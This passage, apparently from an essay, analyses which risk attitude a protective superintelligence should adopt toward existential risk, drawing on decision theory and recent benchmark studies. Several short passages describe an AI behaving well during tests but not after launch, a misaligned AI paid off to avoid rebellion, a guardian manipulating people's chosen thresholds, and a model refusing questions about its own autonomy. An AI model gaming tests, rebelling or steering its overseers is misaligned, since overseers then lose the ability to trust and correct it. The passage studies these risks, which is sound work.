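If the planner can give 10 units to one of them, it should choose the risk-neutral person, but if it can give only 2, it should choose the cautious one. Neither choice involves any uncertainty, so many people will find it odd that the pair's attitudes to risk decide who benefits. The result also depends on the common scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber prefer one on which caution is always a burden, so that a cautious person counts as worse off even after a gamble goes well. They also mention Matthew Adler's scale, on which more cautious people count as better off between two reference points.

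Cibinel also considers a rule under which one policy is at least as good as another only if everyone finds it so. The rule then ranks each outcome according to the policy that produced it. Under this rule, risk attitudes never determine who deserves a benefit. But suppose everyone prefers a gamble with a 5% chance of catastrophe to a safe future. If the catastrophe happens, the rule still ranks it above the safe future, because the ranking depends only on which policy people preferred and not on how they fare.

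Giving up ex ante Pareto seems the most serious drawback for a guardian. Its authority to take risks with people's lives presumably depends partly on their agreement, and a rule that can override a preference everyone shares weakens that authority. The drawback of using people's own utilities is more tolerable for existential risks, because the guardian is mostly choosing between gambles and seldom dividing a fixed benefit. But the guardian still has to justify the scale it uses for those utilities, which in the earlier example moved the threshold from 30% to 36%.

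### When the gamble decides who exists

All of these results assume a fixed group of people, but an existential gamble affects how many people will ever live. Mogensen argues that weighing first breaks down altogether in such cases. To work out how good a gamble is for someone, we need to know their welfare in every possible outcome. Someone who doesn't exist in one of the outcomes has no welfare there, so the value of the gamble for them is undefined. Adding first avoids this problem because we can always add up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome. Mogensen considers three ways to repair weighing first.

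The simplest approach is to consider only the risk attitudes of people who will certainly exist. A guardian could respect living people's attitudes to risks to their own lives and treat possible future people as a separate, impersonal matter. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable but notes that it makes respect for people's attitudes nearly irrelevant to the long-run future. The approach would also defeat Buchak's argument for caution about the climate, to the extent that our choices determine which future people exist.

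A more ambitious repair assesses each person's prospects on the assumption that they exist. For each possible population, we work out how good the gamble is for each member, given that this population exists, and add up the results. We then apply a risk function to the chances of the different populations. Mogensen tests this with an example by Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone has the risk function p². A dash means the person doesn't exist.

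| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, under gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, under gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only difference is that H gives Csaba a life worth living in the third state. But the rule ranks H lower.

- Under G, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10. The gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or 6.67.
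- Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same three people, so the rule treats them as a single possibility. Afryea has an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 2.5 to her, and so does Beom-seok. Csaba's even chance of 1 is worth 0.25. The sum is 5.25, and the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or 4.56.

Adding a good life lowers the value because it changes how the rule groups the states. Grouping never matters with expected utility, but with a risk function, combining several outcomes into one before weighing them can change the answer. Summing first sensibly ranks H (6.78) above G (6.67), but it can go against what everyone prefers.

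The last repair assigns a welfare of zero to people who never exist, as some philosophers do. Mogensen finds this incredible, since non-existent people have no level of welfare, just as they have no height. Even someone who accepts it has reason to hesitate before combining it with weighing first. Suppose that exactly one of 100 possible people will exist, each with a 1% chance, and that whoever exists will have a life worth 1. With r(p) = p², the prospect is worth 0.0001 to each of them, or 0.01 in total. If the life is worth −1 instead, the total is −1.99. A future with 99 good lives for every equally bad one would then count as worse than extinction, because nobody knows in advance who will be born.

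Pettigrew's reply to Mogensen doesn't address gambles of this kind. He doesn't need to, because his own method adds up people's welfare first and so can evaluate any gamble over future populations. But by Mogensen's argument, he can't claim that this method respects the attitudes of the people in those populations, which was the reason for giving their caution extra weight.

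## Which risk attitude a protective superintelligence should adopt

Every way of combining people's attitudes to risk has a serious drawback, but a guardian can't wait for a perfect rule, because it accepts some level of risk whatever it does. Its designers have five main options. The guardian could:

- maximize expected value
- follow the average or median attitude of the population
- adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable
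- maximize expected value beneath a fixed risk ceiling
- enforce a threshold that people set and revise

### Expected value and mistakes about value

A guardian will make a huge number of connected decisions, so it needs a rule that keeps them consistent. Unlike a risk-avoidant guardian, which may forbid research out of distrust of its own later choices, an expected-value maximizer never forbids research for that reason. Its designers also don't have to pick a threshold, since the threshold follows from the size of the gain, G.

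This means that a mistake about G is also a mistake about how much risk to take. Suppose a guardian believes that a technology would make the future ten times better, when people who thought about it carefully would say 10% better. The guardian would accept an extinction risk of up to 90% instead of 9%. With a large enough overestimate of the gain, the rule would allow any risk short of certain extinction.

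Designers can't expect to get a guardian's values exactly right. So someone can accept expected-value maximization as the correct theory of rational choice and still not want to build a guardian that follows it without restrictions.

### Five groups and one technology

A guardian that follows the population has to combine many thresholds into one. Suppose humanity consists of five equal groups, and a new technology would greatly improve everyone's life if it didn't cause extinction. Everyone agrees on how likely extinction is, but the groups would accept risks of at most 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, respectively.

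| Rule | Threshold | Share of people who would accept that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.5% | 100% |
| Median | 5% | 60% |
| Mean | 17.5% | 40% |
| Harsanyi's rule, with the present future worth 1 to everyone | 26.8% | 20% |

The median is the highest risk that a majority accepts. The boldest group pulls the mean far above the median, to a level that three out of five people would refuse. The mean is also easy to manipulate. If the boldest group claimed it would accept any risk, the mean would rise to 25.5%, while the median would stay at 5%.

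The mean has some theoretical support, because Harsanyi's rule also gives 17.5% if the improved future is worth 1 to everyone. But the result depends on the scale, as the last row of the table shows, so averaging is not a neutral way to settle the disagreement.

The guardian is risking the population's lives, which is a good reason to let the population's attitude decide. But under the median rule, two out of five people face a risk they would have refused. Democracies often impose risks on minorities, for example by building nuclear power stations, but seldom a risk of killing everyone. The median is also hard to measure, since rewording a question about deaths can reverse most people's answers.

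Requiring unanimity would protect all five groups, but in the real population of eight billion, some people would refuse any risk. The threshold would then be zero, which no guardian can achieve.

### The most cautious reasonable attitude

Buchak's five-to-one limit avoids this problem by excluding unreasonable caution. A guardian as cautious as this limit allows could justify its risk-taking to every reasonable person, including future people.

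The rule is less protective than it sounds. If the technology would double the value of everyone's future, a power function at Buchak's limit gives a threshold of 24%, which is higher than four of the five groups would accept. Either those groups are unreasonably cautious, or they don't think the improved future would be twice as good. For example, a group at Buchak's limit that accepts a 0.5% risk must think the technology would make the future only 1.3% better. The guardian would have to decide which explanation is right before it could overrule anyone.

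Caution also harms people. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If a guardian refused a technology that would have prevented most of these deaths, the dying could reasonably complain that it was too cautious. Buchak's principle discounts this complaint without explanation.

### A ceiling as protection against the guardian's own mistakes

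Under a fixed ceiling of, say, 1%, a protective superintelligence that overestimated a technology's value tenfold would still refuse any greater risk. People could also check whether it was keeping to the ceiling without agreeing with it about how good different futures are.

A risk ceiling protects people only from outcomes that the guardian counts as catastrophes. If the guardian doesn't count a permanent dictatorship as one, it can establish a dictatorship without exceeding its ceiling. Designers therefore have to define catastrophe correctly, though that is probably easier than correctly valuing every possible future.

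The strongest objection is still that the ceiling's exact level is arbitrary and treats nearly identical risks differently. This is a modest problem if the ceiling is a safeguard that people add to an imperfect superintelligence, not a claim about which futures are better.

### One decision or all of them

Any threshold needs a scope, and Thoma (2022) describes a similar problem for simpler machines in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An artificial agent such as a self-driving car acts on behalf of people, but it's often unclear which people. It might act for its user, who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of similar machines. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

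Who a machine acts for affects how it should treat risk, because users face a decision once and designers face it many times. In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose to save the one person, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if designers must decide a hundred such cases at once, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and the chance that it saves fewer than the safe option is under 0.5%.

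Her other example shows that the machine may have to act against its user's judgement. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

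Thoma sees drawbacks in both perspectives. If machines copy cautious users, more people almost certainly die. If they follow the designers' perspective, companies and governments control choices that individuals used to make, and users live with the results of decisions they wouldn't have made. Letting each person choose their own risk settings is one way to respect reasonable disagreement. That works to some extent for cars, but it can't work for extinction because nobody can choose a private level of extinction risk.

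A guardian resembles the designers in Thoma's argument more than the users, because it controls the whole series of decisions. But extinction risks accumulate over a series, whereas the risks in her examples average out. If a guardian makes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

In the example with five groups, whether the threshold covers each decision or all decisions together matters more than which group the guardian follows. If the guardian applied the most cautious group's 0.5% to each of 1,000 decisions, the total risk could reach 99.3%. If it applied the boldest group's 60% to all 1,000 decisions together, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.09%. A survey that asks people for their threshold without saying what it covers is therefore almost useless to a guardian.

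Expected-value maximization largely avoids this difficulty. If each of the 1,000 decisions carries a 0.01% risk and multiplies the value of the future by 1.0002, each is worth taking. So is the whole series, which carries a 9.5% risk but makes the future 22% better. A ceiling has to apply to the total risk, so the guardian needs some way to divide it among decisions. The sensible way is to allow the risks that bring the largest gains per unit of risk, as maximizing expected value beneath the ceiling does.

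### Risk alignment in today's AI agents

Developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, already have to decide how much risk to take on other people's behalf. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two ways to think about an agent. As a proxy, it represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. As an off-the-shelf tool, it exists to produce good results, and its developers should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. An assistant that arranges your meetings is more like a proxy, and an investment package that experts put together is more like a tool.

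The right risk attitude depends partly on why people care about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client's caution was only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing. If the client cares about avoiding such risks for its own sake, the adviser has still deprived them of something. Similarly, suppose a protective superintelligence accepted a 20% risk of extinction without people's agreement and humanity happened to survive. Most survivors would surely think it had wronged them, whatever they had gained, which suggests that people don't see their caution as just a strategy.

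Clatterbuck and colleagues don't think an AI should copy every risk attitude. A self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, partly because other people would bear the risk. Extinction is the extreme case of a risk that falls on others, so a protective superintelligence can't defer to any one person's attitude. It could act as a proxy for humanity, but then it would need a rule for combining people's attitudes, such as taking the median.

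Current AI systems don't follow any of these models reliably. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a higher or lower one. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched from one option to the other. Recent models were mostly close to risk-neutral. Older models usually calculated the expected value correctly too, but details of the situation more often outweighed it in their choices.

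In choices about abstract tokens, five of the nine models behaved differently depending on who would benefit, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for anyone else. Offered a gamble worth ten tokens on average, Kimi K3 switched to a guaranteed amount at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 whoever would benefit, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. The five models seem to assume that people are cautious, although nobody had told them the risk attitudes of the people they were choosing for.

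The four most advanced models in a test with dollar amounts also became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value to avoid a gamble worth $10 on average and 24% to avoid one worth $10 million. Low-stakes tests therefore don't show how a system will behave when the stakes are high. The test also used only 50/50 gambles, so it can't show how any model would treat a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

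Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models and the most sensitive to context. In an example about teachers' pensions, it gave a small-scale version of maxipok, writing that the fund should maximize the probability of meeting its obligations, not its expected return. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reveal how a model decides. Claude Opus 5's caution also varied with the format of the question, while the other leading models in that test hardly changed. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. On a question about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the safe option did. A guardian can't avoid a decision by refusing to answer, because doing nothing leaves the baseline risk in place.

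*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports instead that models' risk attitudes cluster near the human average and vary much less than people's do. It suggests that training on many people's feedback averages their attitudes. This is only a conjecture, and the two findings are hard to compare because the tests differed. If the conjecture is right, developers have been giving their systems the population's average risk attitude without deciding to.

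Developers can try to train a particular risk attitude, but it may not carry over to catastrophic stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues compared three methods of making models risk-averse. The effect carried over only partially from low stakes to astronomically high ones. This is discouraging for a protective superintelligence, since its designers could train it only on small or imaginary risks.

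Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems risk-averse for a different reason. It suggests training them to value extra resources less the more they already have. For example, they would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it to cooperate, since it would prefer a modest wage to a risky rebellion. In one calculation, it would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

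That caution concerns the AI's own resources, not the risks it takes for others. Forethought compares these systems to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. A guardian could likewise be very cautious about its own power while following people's wishes about existential risk. But the payments work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive them than to win a rebellion. A guardian powerful enough to protect all of humanity could probably be almost certain of winning, so its designers couldn't rely on payments.

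### When the risk estimate may be wrong

A threshold is useful only if the guardian can tell whether an activity meets it, and a mistaken analysis can hide most of the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that the mistake may lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. The total risk is

(chance the analysis is sound × calculated risk) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

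Suppose a guardian calculates a 0.3% chance of catastrophe from an activity. If there is a 2% chance that its analysis is flawed, and a 20% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about 0.7%. This exceeds the most cautious group's limit of 0.5%, although the original estimate was below it.

The second term matters most when the calculated risk is very low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist saying in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is a one in a million chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 10⁻¹².

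A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer mistakes than physicists do, but people would have trouble confirming this. To be 95% confident that an analyst fails less than once in a million analyses, you need about three million checked analyses without a failure, compared with about 600 for a failure rate below 0.5%. Even then, the checked analyses would have to resemble the ones that matter, and nobody can check a prediction about extinction by waiting to see if it happens.

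A ceiling of one in a billion would therefore be mostly symbolic. People couldn't tell whether the guardian was obeying it, and a guardian that admitted it could be wrong might have to forbid nearly everything new. The possibility of error still favours refusing particular projects, because it usually raises the estimated danger of activities thought to be safe. But it also counts against a ceiling so low that no analysis could show compliance with it.

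Some people go further and say that heeding tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything, because someone can always claim that an enormous disaster is possible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. It adds that rough and contested estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Both replies seem right, but only the second helps a guardian with an everyday decision about a new medicine or power source, where the claimed risks may be tiny.

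### Keeping options open

Even a risk-neutral guardian has a reason to be careful with gambles that can't be undone. Suppose a technology would double the value of the future if it's safe and cause extinction if it's not, and the guardian thinks there is a 40% chance that it's not. If the guardian can only adopt the technology now, it maximizes expected value by accepting, since the gamble is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times the value of the future without the technology. But if ten years of research would reveal whether the technology is safe, the guardian could wait and adopt it only if it is, which is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.6.

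Waiting is harmful because people die and other dangers continue. If waiting loses a share c of the future's value, launching a technology that doubles this value is better than waiting only when the risk is below 2c/(1 + c), up to the usual limit of 50%.

| Share of the future's value lost by waiting | Highest risk an expected-value maximizer accepts now |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
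| 33% or more | 50% |

If the baseline risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten years of waiting loses about 0.1% of the future. An expected-value maximizer would then refuse to launch immediately at any risk above 0.2%, a stricter limit than that of the most cautious of the five groups. Much of the apparent risk aversion in people's answers about new technology might therefore be a sensible preference for finding out more. The table exaggerates the effect somewhat, because real research seldom settles a question completely.

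Refusing isn't always reversible either. A guardian that forbids a technology may also forbid the experiments that would show it to be safe, or the people who wanted it may lose the ability to argue for it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a temporary refusal becomes permanent, and waiting has no other downside. An expected-value maximizer would then accept an extinction risk of up to 9%, rather than none. Extinction is still the worse mistake in this example, because it loses the whole future, while a permanent refusal loses only the improvement.

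This suggests that a guardian's refusals should expire unless it renews them for a stated reason. It should also allow, and perhaps fund, research that could prove it wrong. Otherwise, a guardian could justify each refusal as a way to keep options open and end up closing off most of them.

### Choosing a policy for uncertain evidence

If the guardian can learn, it has to choose a policy that specifies what to do after each possible result. Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence includes a model of this kind. In it, developers have built a system but don't know how dangerous it is. They think the probability that launching it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%.

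Developers then work on safety and run a test each time they have cut the system's risk by another 20%. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r and otherwise passes. A test like this separates terrible systems from fairly good ones but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

If we leave out the safety work and treat each test as independent, our estimate of the average risk starts at 50% and changes to about 20% after one pass or about 80% after one failure. The table applies this to the five groups.

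| Highest risk the group accepts | Passes in a row needed before launch |
|---|---|
| 60% | none |
| 20% | 1 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 2% | 28 |
| 0.5% | never |

The most cautious group would never launch based on tests alone, because even the safest system in the model starts with a 1% risk. It would have to wait for safety work to make the system safer.

Even these rules are too simple, because they keep the risk cutoff fixed even when the rate of safety progress changes. Under Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, the faster safety is improving, the lower the risk must be before launch. He expects progress to be very fast in the first weeks or months after the system is built, fairly fast for another year or so, and then slower. The same decision-maker should therefore refuse a 20% risk in the first month, when a short wait would greatly reduce it, but might accept that risk years later.

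Bostrom calculated the best policy numerically. It is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to wait longer if it keeps failing them. In most of his scenarios, the average delay is short but above zero, and when the system isn't very dangerous initially, launch typically comes within a year or two. Testing raises expected utility only slightly, which Bostrom attributes largely to his assumption that the tests are few and weak.

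His policy depends on the values in his model, which counts only people now alive. Someone who counted future generations would want far more passes. The test results are also probably too optimistic, since a dangerous system might recognize a test and behave well until launch. Seven passes would then be much weaker evidence than seven independent passes. Mikaelson and colleagues note that models can sometimes detect artificial test environments.

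Under the model, though, a guardian shouldn't use one fixed risk threshold, because two guardians with the same attitude to risk will accept different risks if one can run more tests or expects faster progress. Bostrom says testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, so a guardian that would launch after either seven passes or seven failures gains nothing from testing.

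### Doubt about the right attitude

The guardian, or its designers, might be unsure which attitude to risk is correct. Resolving this uncertainty by averaging the candidates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, also involves an attitude to risk.

Suppose the guardian thinks that expected-value maximization and a cautious theory with the risk function r(p) = p² are equally likely to be right, and a technology would double the value of the future. Under both theories, we can give refusing a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. If the probability of survival is s, accepting is worth 2s under expected-value maximization and 2s² under the cautious theory.

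| How the guardian combines the two theories | Threshold |
|---|---|
| It follows the more permissive theory | 50% |
| It takes the ordinary average of the two values | 38% |
| It applies p² again, giving more weight to the worse value | 33% |
| It follows the more cautious theory | 29% |

The ordinary average is risk-neutral about which theory is right, so someone who favours the cautious theory has no reason to accept it as a fair compromise. If they proposed the third method instead, someone who favours expected value could object to that. Averaging over these methods would raise the same question.

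Averaging can still be useful, because people who disagree about risk may find it easier to agree on a compromise than on a theory, even though no argument shows that the compromise is neutral. The two theories differ by 21 percentage points, while the two averages in the table differ by only five. But an ordinary average doesn't protect against recklessness if one of the theories is reckless, for the reason Beckstead and Thomas gave.

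### A threshold that people set and revise

If no theory settles which risk attitude the guardian should adopt, people could choose the threshold themselves through some political process. The guardian would first explain the risks and benefits, then enforce their choice. People could change the threshold later to correct mistakes or use what they learn. This arrangement comes closest to meeting Häggström's demand that developers get people's agreement before gambling with everyone's lives.

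Its worst weakness is that people may not survive to lower a threshold they set too high, though they can raise one they set too low as long as the guardian still listens. If the five groups take turns in power, and each accepts one gamble at the highest risk it tolerates, humanity's chance of surviving all five is 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 30%, mostly because the boldest group accepts a 60% risk.

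Designers can reduce this problem by making the threshold harder to raise than to lower. If raising it required the support of 80% of people, the groups in the example would settle on 2%. Setting one threshold for total risk would also stop each generation from using up a full allowance. The supermajority rule would still be unfair to old and sick people, who can't wait for broad agreement, and it would give cautious people more power than bold ones. These drawbacks seem acceptable because extinction is irreversible, but people who expect to die before enough others agree will object.

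People could also choose the threshold badly. They give inconsistent answers about extinction, and the guardian would supply most of their information. Because it would be far more capable than they are, it might persuade them to accept nearly any threshold it wanted, even without lying. People would therefore need sources of advice that the guardian doesn't control, and it would be wise to decide, before building the guardian, how the threshold can change.

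People who don't exist yet can't vote, although they have the most to lose from extinction. Living people might reasonably gamble for longer lives at odds that would be terrible for everyone who could come later. Buchak's cautious default is most useful here. It could give voters a reason to set the ceiling below the risk they would accept for themselves, without governing every decision.

The most defensible arrangement probably combines two candidates. People would set a ceiling on total existential risk, make it hard to raise, and let the guardian maximize expected value beneath it, with any refusals by the guardian expiring after a time. The ceiling limits the harm from mistakes about value, and the maximization keeps the guardian from taking risks for trivial gains or rejecting large gains for trivial reductions in risk. The arrangement can still override preferences that everyone shares,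 because the guardian ignores people's caution about any risk below the ceiling. People who object could tell it to use their own utilities below the ceiling too, if they can agree on a scale for comparing them.
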